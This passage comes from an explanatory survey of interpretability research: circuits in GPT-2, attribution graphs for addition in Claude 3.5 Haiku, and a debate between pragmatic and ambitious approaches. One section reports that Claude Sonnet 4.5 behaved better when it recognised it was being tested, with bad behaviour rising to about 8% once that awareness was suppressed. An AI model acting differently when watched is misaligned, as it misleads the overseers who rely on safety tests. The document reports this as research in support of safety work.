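where p is 1 if the position signal points to the first "John" and −1 if it points to "Mary", and t is 1 if the name signal is "John", 0 if it is an unrelated name and −1 if it is "Mary". With the position reversed and the name left alone, the formula gives −1.32 and the measured gap was −0.99, so the model preferred "John". The heads therefore pass on mostly a position, much like the pointers that Prakash and colleagues later found in Llama.

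### Faithful, complete and minimal

In one of three tests of the circuit, Wang and colleagues measured its faithfulness by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three unrelated names. The gap fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

If a model had two copies of a circuit and either was enough for the task, one copy alone would score perfectly on faithfulness, and the test would miss the other. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the researcher removes the same heads from both. They stayed similar when Wang and colleagues removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found some that left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original gap. Evidently, parts of the model outside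 the circuit's 26 heads can perform much of the task.

Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. Removing each head changed the gap by at least 1% of its original size, though some heads had this effect only after others had been removed.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without any backup or negative name movers, was about as faithful as the full one, so Wang and colleagues couldn't have chosen which heads to include by faithfulness alone. The simpler circuit did worse when whole classes of heads were removed, but both did about equally badly in the search for damaging combinations. The full circuit leaves out the MLPs, which stayed in place throughout. The model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, and Wang and colleagues left their role for later work.

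### When other heads take over

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers when they removed all three name movers at once and the gap shrank by only 5%. Other heads had started copying "Mary". Before the removal, four of the eight backups behaved like weak name movers, while the rest did various things. One, for example, attended mostly to "John".

Wang and colleagues guessed that this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. When they replaced the output of a whole attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and some MLPs that normally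 lower the score of the most likely word lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that this self-repair also happens with single heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of repair varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

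Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the final layer normalisation rather than from backup components. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the normalisation divides it by a smaller number, which scales up everything that remains.

Some compensation may also be a side effect of how layers normally interact. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. The size of the correction depends on what the previous layer wrote, so removing that layer would also remove the correction. If one layer adds 5 to a score and the next subtracts 1, removing the first would lower the score by only 4. GPT-2 doesn't have this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup name movers.

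Software also has redundancy. A website may switch to a second server when the first fails, but somebody wrote the check that triggers the switch, and an engineer can find it in the code. Nobody has found such a check in GPT-2, so it is unclear whether the backups belong to the circuit. They contribute little when the model runs normally, but they are needed to explain what happens when the name movers are removed. Because of this self-repair, an ablation that doesn't hurt performance is weak evidence that the ablated part was inactive.

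### The same heads in another task

A subroutine is useful partly because many parts of a program can call it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for similar reuse in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model. They found that it solves the name task with much the same circuit as the smaller model. They then gave it one worked example followed by a question like this: on the table there is a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter. What colour is the pencil?

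The two tasks have little grammar in common, but both require the model to copy one of several candidates from earlier in the text. Merullo and colleagues ranked the heads by importance and kept the top 2% for each task. Of the 32 heads on at least one list, 25 were on both. On the colour task, the model used three new heads that collect information about which object the question concerns, but didn't make good use of three inhibition heads and a negative name mover. By contrast, the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete a range of years with a later year shares almost nothing with the name circuit.

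GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. The three inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of concentrating it on the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative name mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

This intervention is good evidence of reuse. Adjusting only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the name movers attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names. The connection between the two classes of head therefore works for colours as well as names, although the model doesn't use it properly in this task. The model couldn't make this repair on its own, because the researchers had to know the wrong colours in advance.

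The figure of 25 out of 32 depends on the 2% cut-off, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure overlap. No cut-off is needed for compiled programs, because two programs that call the same subroutine contain a reference to the same address.

### Mary was happy

The three-step method should fail if both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues used this prediction to design texts that would cause errors, for example by adding "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for ordinary sentences. Repeating "John" instead of "Mary" did not raise the error rate. These results support the circuit, because it led to a correct prediction about sentences outside the original templates.

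But the model still gets most of these sentences right, which the three-step method can't explain. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested both the model and the isolated circuit on similar sentences:

| Sentence | Gap in the model | Gap in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
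| "Mary was happy" added | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary sat on a bench" added as well | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit did much better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit. In the full model, the heads that detect repeats can respond to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and one important S-inhibition head divides its attention between the two. In the original sentences only "John" was repeated, so the circuit includes only the route from the second "John" to these heads. Isolating the circuit cuts the route from the second "Mary", which removes the confusing information and leaves a clear signal to avoid "John".

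Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits using the altered sentences. They found all the same heads, plus some extra connections from the input. The heads therefore generalised well, but the list of connections was correct only for the kind of sentence used to find it. A programmer who tested a function only on lists without repeats might also miss a branch that handles repeats, but could still find it by reading the code.

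The circuit can also fail on sentences that fit the original templates. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared the circuit's predicted probabilities for every possible next word with the model's, and looked for the largest differences instead of the average. Many of the worst cases involved one person giving the other a kiss or a necklace. Heads outside the circuit may respond to romance, and averaging over mostly unromantic sentences would then hide their contribution.

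This test is harder than Wang and colleagues', which compared only the two names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also replaced activations with ones from sentences that could mention a different place and object, which may explain some of the mismatch. The circuit for completing a range of years did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's.

### What to put in place of the rest

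Researchers can't run a circuit by itself, as an engineer can test a subroutine by calling it with chosen inputs, because the circuit's heads read from a residual stream to which every other part of the network has contributed. They have to replace those contributions with something, and the result depends on the replacement they choose.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, remeasured the name circuit's faithfulness in several reasonable ways. They replaced activations with an average or with those from a single other sentence, cut whole heads or only particular connections, and made the replacements at every word or only where the circuit didn't specify a head. Depending on these choices, faithfulness ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The version that cut connections at specific words best matches what Wang and colleagues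 claimed about the circuit, but its median faithfulness was well over 100%.

The faithfulness score even depends on whether we average the gaps before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's gap is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit seems 100% faithful. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The circuit in this example matches the model on average but not on either sentence. Miller and colleagues found that the name circuit's scores on individual sentences varied widely.

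Miller and colleagues argue that some of these choices amount to different questions. Their clearest example is the Tracr program that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are x. The attention head that does the averaging needs to know each token's position, but whether the connection that supplies the positions counts as part of the circuit depends on the test. If researchers replace its signal with zeros, the program breaks, so the connection counts. If they replace it with the signal from another text, nothing changes, because the positions are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on in every text. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic methods for finding circuits against the circuit that is correct when signals are replaced with zeros, although the methods used signals from other texts. All three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that is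 correct for signals from other texts, and had all three methods cut individual connections, each method found the circuit perfectly.

A faithfulness score therefore depends on both the circuit and the values that replace activations outside it. Averages over sentences that all end in a name preserve the prediction that a name comes next, so a researcher studying how GPT-2 makes that prediction should use zeros instead. The average should be used to study only how the model selects between "Mary" and "John".

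### Choosing the worse circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between candidate circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested how well this works. They ran four automatic methods on four tasks, including the name task, and compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that the same method had found for the same task. The faithfulness score measured how close a circuit's predicted probabilities were to the model's. They then checked which circuit in each pair more often gave the model's actual answer on new prompts (or, for the year task, a valid year).

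When the rest of the network's activations were replaced with those from other prompts, which is standard practice, the worse circuit got the better score in 13% to 24% of the pairs, depending on the method. Most of these errors were small, with the better-scoring circuit worse by only one or two percentage points on average. Some disagreement is also natural, because a circuit can have slightly more accurate probabilities and still get the top answer wrong more often.

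Geng and colleagues also made their own candidate circuits by swapping parts in and out of known ones. Other ways of replacing signals produced worse errors. When they replaced signals with zeros in the year task, the worse circuit got the better score in 53% of pairs, and in those pairs it was worse by about 26 percentage points on average.

Geng and colleagues think this happens because the replaced signals change the conditions in which the circuit's own parts operate. They took 100 pairs of circuits in which the worse one had consistently scored better, and restored some of the signals that the parts would receive in the intact model. In 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that made the better circuit score better, including on new prompts, and sometimes restoring a few connections was enough. They tried up to 50 sets per pair, so the experiment shows that restoring signals can change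 which circuit scores better, but not that restoring an arbitrary set would usually help.

Their measure of which circuit is better has the same limitation. They also calculated it with the rest of the network replaced, so it can't show which circuit is closer to what the unmodified model does.

### Patching a direction nobody uses

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that patching a few directions in activation space can also mislead, by creating an "interpretability illusion". According to Geng and colleagues' summary of this line of work, the patch can change the output through a pathway that is dormant in normal use.

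For example, suppose a layer holds two numbers, u and v. The first is 1 when Mary is the right answer and −1 when John is. Later parts of the model use only v, which is 0 for all these sentences. The activations (u, v) are therefore (1, 0) for Mary and (−1, 0) for John, and neither number affects the choice.

Now a researcher patches the direction (0.71, 0.71), which is halfway between u and v. The value along this direction is 0.71 in the Mary run and −0.71 in the John run. Replacing 0.71 with −0.71 in the Mary run subtracts 1 from both numbers, which turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). Since v is now −1, the output may change from "Mary" to "John". The researcher would conclude that this direction stores the answer, although the model doesn't use it for that. Patching the whole layer would expose the mistake, because copying both numbers would give (−1, 0) and leave the output unchanged.

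Defenders of the method can answer that a direction may mix several numbers because the network spreads a variable over them. A pathway that is idle on the tested sentences may also do the same job on others, as the backup name movers do when the regular ones are removed. Whether to call the result an illusion depends on whether the researcher wants to know how the model normally gets its answer or which parts could produce it. The issue affects any study that edits selected directions, including Wu, Geiger and Millière's work on variable assignment. The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most, since this can find idle pathways as easily as active ones.

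### Where a circuit ends

A circuit differs from a subroutine mainly in its boundary, not in redundancy or shared parts, which ordinary programs also have. A programmer who writes a function declares its inputs and outputs, and the programming language largely enforces them. Some functions also read variables defined elsewhere, but an engineer can see where this happens in the code. Compilation can blur the boundary, but it existed in the source code, so there is something to recover.

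Researchers draw a circuit's boundary themselves. Wang and colleagues included a backup name mover if its effect was above 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary. They report that the exact choice of backups has little effect on the circuit's behavior. But a lower threshold would have produced a larger circuit, and starting from sentences with two Marys would have produced different connections. Faithfulness can't determine where the boundary should be, because it depends on what replaces everything outside the circuit.

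One connection inside the circuit does resemble an interface: the S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal about what to avoid. When Wang and colleagues reversed that signal, the model predicted the other name. In a larger model performing a different task, Merullo and colleagues corrected what the inhibition heads attended to, and the name movers responded as expected.

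## Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku: tracing one computation at a time

The circuit that supplies "Mary" consists only of attention heads. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that focuses on the MLPs instead. It breaks the MLPs' work into small steps, takes the attention patterns as given, and produces a diagram of how a model reached its answer to one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One of the simplest examples is the sum 36 + 59.

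### A stand-in for the MLPs

The method relies on transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and approximate a model's MLPs. A transcoder has many more units, called features, than the MLP it approximates, but only a few are active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had already used transcoders to trace circuits in small language models (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024).

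Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP there and in every later layer. The imitation of the MLP in layer 3, for example, is

ŷ_3 = D_13 a_1 + D_23 a_2 + D_33 a_3,

where a_1 lists how active each feature of layer 1 is, and D_13 holds the vectors that those features write to layer 3. Training makes the imitations as accurate as possible while penalising active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

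Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". Ameisen and colleagues tested one built from a smaller, 18-layer model, using texts where the original model had predicted the next token correctly but without much confidence. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's only half the time.

That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular answer, so they built a corrected version for each prompt. If an MLP adds 10 to some number and the transcoder accounts for only 8, they add the missing 2 as an error term. They also fix the attention heads' shares and the divisors in layer normalisation at their values from the original run. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, but because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the features explain anything.

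### The attribution graph

With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

(activation of s) × (weight from s to t).

If s has an activation of 2 and the weight is 3, s contributes 6. Ameisen and colleagues draw each contribution as an arrow in an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so they remove the least influential parts of the graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.

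Hundreds of nodes can remain, so researchers group similar features by hand. In one example, the model has to abbreviate the name of a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. Three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but they all matter here only because the word starts with D, so the researchers group them together. Grouping makes the graph readable, but a person has to decide which differences to ignore.

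### Two routes to 95

Feature labels are easier to check for addition than for most tasks. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation on a 100-by-100 grid. A feature that responds to a particular total shows up as a diagonal stripe, and one that responds to the last digits of both numbers shows up as evenly spaced dots. The plots showed that several labels were wrong. For example, the researchers had labeled one feature "the total ends in 5" based on the texts where it was active, but it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

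For 36 + 59, the main steps in the graph are roughly these:

| | Route for the size | Route for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the numbers | Near 36, near 60 | Ends in 6, ends in 9 |
| Properties of the pair | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 |
| Property of the total | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The next closest, 85, is 7 away, so the estimate doesn't have to be exact. In fact, any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer. The model also doesn't need to carry a 1 from the ones to the tens, because the estimate already covers the whole total. (The full graph has another route of intermediate precision.)

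Features in the middle row work like entries in an addition table. The model needs at least one intermediate step like this because a feature can't detect a total directly from the two numbers. Before its threshold, a feature's input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same amount as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since both pairs have 1 and 2 as first numbers and 3 and 4 as second numbers. If a feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both of those inputs are positive, so at least one of the other two must be positive. A feature for "the total is 5" would then also respond to a total of 4 or 6.

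### Reversing a digit

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, usually by negating their activations. Negating the features for "ends in 6" weakened the route for the last digit but left the route for the size mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Negating the features for approximate size weakened the route for the size and did not affect the one for the last digit. This is good evidence that the two routes are largely separate.

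Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The answer 98 could suggest that the model added the remaining digit to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. If so, reversing "ends in 9" should have given an answer ending in 2, since 6 + 6 = 12, but it gave 91.

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in some academic citations, and Lindsey and colleagues got a more convincing result from one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the model has to predict 1995 (1959 + 36) as the year of volume 36. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as the label implies. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements and in a column of costs that rose by a fixed amount, so it resembles a subroutine in that the model reuses it in different contexts.

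A subroutine also has to return a value that the calling code can use in several ways. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model (4 + 5) * 3 and found that features for 4 + 5 made it more likely to answer 9. Other features indicated that the calculation wasn't finished, and these led the model to use the 9 as an intermediate result and answer 27. So the model doesn't completely separate computing a number from writing it, but it can use the context to override its default of writing the number it computed.

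These interventions have weaknesses. Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention shares fixed, even though the interventions might have changed them, and usually chose the layers where an intervention had the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues add that their method of intervening automatically produces some of the changes in later features, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

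### The carried 1

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph for this version of the question contained the same kinds of features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues think that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. Neither process requires the explanation to match the calculation. Similarly, a comment in a program can describe a method that the code doesn't use. This is one example from one model, but it shows that a fluent explanation of a correct answer can be wrong about how the model found it.

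### A record of one run

An attribution graph is more like a trace, a record of what a program did on a particular run, than like source code. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* (2025) compares the method to rolling back a tape. Suppose a program sets `adult` to 1 if `age` is at least 18. A trace for somebody aged 30 would record that the program wrote a 1, but not what it would do for somebody aged 17. Each arrow in an attribution graph likewise depends on the activations for one prompt, so the graph for 36 + 59 doesn't show how the model computes 36 + 58.

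The graph also leaves out decisions that a trace would normally include. In the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an induction head finds "Sally" because it follows the earlier "Aunt". The attribution graph takes the head's attention as given, so it shows only that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", without the search that found it. For multiple-choice questions, the graph mostly shows the model copying the letter of the correct option, not how it determined which option was correct.

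Inactive features are also missing from the trace, even though they can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar people and answerable questions switch them off. To explain why the model invents an answer, researchers have to know why the "can't answer" features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but they had to guess what to look for.

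A description closer to source code would cover the connections that hold for every prompt. Transcoders make this possible in principle, because if a connection doesn't pass through an attention head, its weight is the same for every prompt and only the activation changes. This is difficult because there are millions of features, and many pairs have a large weight between them even though they are never active together. Such a weight has no effect in practice, like code that never runs.

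For addition, Ameisen and colleagues avoided most of this clutter by keeping only features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for "say a number ending in 5" receive input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. This describes how the model adds in general, but it is much longer than the single operator a programmer would use. Their map of the smaller, 18-layer model has 2,931 features.

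### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify. They add that even their successful examples capture only a small part of what the model does. The published examples therefore show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

Sometimes there are too many error terms to trace a computation. In one prompt, a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training, which is a problem for using the method on unusual prompts.

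A graph without large errors can also be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a toy network whose workings are known. Suppose feature A activates feature B, which then affects the answer. Because a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to many layers, A can supply B's contribution as well as its own. This lowers the penalty on active features, since B no longer needs to be active. The transcoder then produces the right answer in one step, although the network used two.

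The study, a one-week project, found only preliminary evidence of the same problem in real language models. But Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Transcoders that each approximate a single layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder put them all in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out a stage in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other.

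Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the model and in its corrected replacement. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graph for 36 + 59 is therefore a more reliable guide to which properties of the numbers matter than to exactly how many steps the model takes.

### Heuristics, helices and circles

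Nikankin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each favour certain answers. Ameisen and colleagues say these rules closely match the features in their graphs, including those for approximate totals and last digits. Their graphs also show how the rules connect, so they call their version a graph of heuristics.

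Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave the same 10,000 sums to three models, each with about 6 to 8 billion parameters. They started from how the models represent numbers, and found that the models place them along a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. If one turn of the staircase has ten steps, then 6, 16 and 26 are directly above one another, with larger numbers higher up. The models' helix combines several such turns, of 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. They argue that the models add by combining angles, much as small networks do when trained on modular addition.

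Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, published in May 2026, describes a similar mechanism in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. This part of the model adds the numbers separately on each circle. For 36 + 59, the method would work like this:

| Circle | 36 | 59 | Total | Angle between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 180° |
| Modulo 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 72° |
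| Modulo 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 36° |
| Modulo 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 3.6° |

Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the last circle that a small error could turn 95 into 96. Goodfire suspects that the smaller circles, which might otherwise seem unnecessary, help to tell such neighbours apart. If so, the work is divided in nearly the same way as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one route gives the approximate size of the sum and another gives its last digit.

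Llama uses the same layer for dates. When asked which month is six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Individual neurons respond in very similar patterns when the model adds numbers, months or days of the week. When Goodfire moved the result along all the circles at once, the model's answer changed to the corresponding month. But the researchers had to make the circles many times larger than normal to get this effect, so they call the evidence incomplete.

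These accounts mostly describe different levels of the same process. The circles describe how a model arranges numbers, and the heuristics describe when individual units respond to them. A neuron can easily turn one into the other. On the circle modulo 10, the number n is at an angle of 36n degrees, so a neuron that computes

ReLU(cos(36° × (n − 6)) − 0.9)

gives 0.1 for any number ending in 6. For numbers ending in 5 or 7, the cosine is only 0.81, so the output is 0, and other digits give still smaller cosines. Someone who looked only at this neuron would call it a rule for numbers ending in 6, and someone who looked at its inputs would see a circle. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, another Goodfire post, compares single features to the blind men in the fable who each touch one part of an elephant.

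IAIFI's summary calls the algorithm of Kantamneni and Tegmark "fully verified", but Ameisen and colleagues say only that keeping the helix alone preserved much of the models' performance. Ameisen and colleagues also found important features that respond to numbers starting with 9 or 95, which don't repeat at regular intervals and so don't fit on a circle. The two groups studied different models, so each account could be correct for the models it covers.

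A model with a feature for each of the 100 pairs of last digits would have a complete addition table, which is as reliable as any algorithm, even though the word "heuristic" suggests a rule of thumb that sometimes fails. If the table lacked some pairs, the model should make mistakes mainly on those pairs. A model that rotated angles imprecisely would be more likely to give a neighbouring number, whatever the digits were. Comparing these error patterns could therefore show which description is better for predicting a model's mistakes.

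### Studying a model like a mouse

Lindsey and colleagues compare language models to organisms instead of programs. Evolution follows simple principles but has produced intricate bodies, and a simple training procedure has similarly produced intricate models. Even for easy questions, the researchers could describe a model's workings faithfully only with an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

Ameisen makes the same comparison on O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World*. He describes models as "almost grown" because nobody wrote the rules they follow. Researchers therefore look for parts that are active in a given situation, switch them off, and see what changes. He points out that this is how one would usually study a mouse, not a program.

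The comparison describes well how researchers work and why they publish case studies instead of a complete manual, but it doesn't show that a manual is impossible. Jonas and Kording studied a microprocessor in the same way and learned little, even though a clear description of the chip already existed. Lindsey and colleagues themselves caution against taking the parallel between features and cells too literally, because cells are well defined and features are not.

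### A terabyte and a paragraph

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a manual may be impossible. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation existed, they argue, it might be possible to build a much smaller equivalent model. They expect the explanation to leave out the many unusual cases that no simple rule handles correctly. These are often the dangerous cases, where people most need an explanation.

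The first part of this argument doesn't rule out short explanations. Nanda and colleagues' small network had a much shorter description, and Huang and colleagues reduced one transformer's 16-million-line program to three lines. Training had not produced the smallest possible network. But each of those networks did one simple task, while a language model does a great many.

An explanation can also be long without being hard to understand. Nobody can reduce a list of capital cities to a rule, but it is easy to describe how a program looks one up. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of such a lookup in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. A reader could understand this step without knowing every capital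 the model has stored. But the graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the lookup is only part of the explanation.

The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a graph for one prompt reveals little about the next. The method can also fail on the sort of input that safety researchers care about, as the scrambled request for malicious software shows. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons without first explaining the circuits behind them. They note that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following individual molecules. But a direction that represents honesty, for example, is also a very short description of a complicated model, so researchers who use it have to check whether it still works in unusual cases too.

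### The pragmatic turn

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind was also disappointed by progress towards complete explanations. In December 2025, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses a practical AI safety problem, tries the simplest methods first, and judges them by whether they solve a measurable version of the problem.

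One of its main examples comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in 0% of Anthropic's safety tests, partly because it could often tell that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, without needing a detailed explanation of how the model recognised a test. The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%, which suggested that the original figure was too low. The researchers found the most effective direction by comparing just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders, which had taken the field years of work, did no better.

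The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks it relied too much on how accurately the autoencoders reproduced activations. It learned more by trying to use them. For example, it expected detectors built from a few autoencoder features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of text, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. The team also lists obstacles to complete reverse-engineering, including superposition, self-repair, and the growing complexity of models that write out long chains of reasoning and use other software.

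This change makes interpretability more like ordinary reverse engineering in one respect. The practitioners Votipka and colleagues interviewed also concentrated on the parts of a program relevant to their question. But when a simple approach failed, they could rely on decompilers and a well-understood processor. Nothing comparable exists yet for large language models.

Nanda still wants to understand models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he calls for researchers to do "model biology" on worrying behaviour to find out whether it is a real cause for concern, and he recommends probes because they are simple and work. His team considers full reverse-engineering worth pursuing as one bet among several, but thinks its usefulness should also have to be shown on practical tasks.

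### The case for going on

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should still aim to fully understand how networks work. Gao argues that knowing a model's mechanisms can make it much easier to find out what is actually happening, and uses debugging as the main example. A programmer can often fix a fault by trial and error. But if two different faults produce the same symptoms, a fix may remove the symptoms in every test and leave the fault in place. Similarly, a language model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may give the same answers as one that always behaves well.

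The Claude Sonnet 4.5 example partly supports both sides. As the DeepMind team says, researchers discovered something important with a very simple method. However, they couldn't be sure that they had removed all of the model's awareness of being tested, or that subtracting the direction had no other effects. The DeepMind team calls telling the two apart a core difficulty, and a fuller explanation of the mechanism would help.

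Other defenders think that complete explanations are becoming more realistic. Goodfire argues in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that understandable AI is achievable, though it has a commercial interest in that view because it works on interpretability. Cammarata's claims about neurons in October 2026 raised hopes further. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported new work in June on sparse autoencoders, the tools that had disappointed DeepMind. But Lindsey and colleagues had already called their own method a stepping stone and said that cross-layer transcoders were probably not the best way to describe models in the long run.

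Gao's main evidence of progress is that researchers keep finding simpler circuits that pass stricter tests, including in networks that OpenAI trained to have few connections. Studying such networks avoids one weakness of attribution graphs, which explain a second network that imitates the model. Anthropic's researchers then have to check whether the model works the same way. If a network is simple enough to read directly, its own weights can serve as the explanation.

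## Weights as instructions: sparse training and parameter decomposition

Probes, patching and neuron labels all deal with activations, which correspond to program state. The weights correspond to the program itself. They are hard to read in an ordinary network because almost none of them are zero, so every neuron is connected to almost everything it could be connected to. Researchers have tried training networks with simpler weights, such as the networks with few connections that Gao cited as a sign of progress, and dividing the weights of existing networks into simpler pieces.

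### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

Sparse training gives individual slots in the residual stream a special status that they lack in an ordinary transformer. Rotating the stream's vectors would make most of the zero weights nonzero, which the training procedure doesn't allow. Each neuron can also use only a few slots, which discourages spreading a concept over many of them.

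Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they pruned the model by fixing as many parts as possible at their average values while keeping the error below a set limit. A part could be, for example, a single neuron or one channel inside an attention head, so the parts were much smaller than the whole heads in GPT-2's circuit for names. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense (ordinary) models that predicted text equally well.

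### Closing a string

In Python, a string must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit that chooses the closing mark has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text.

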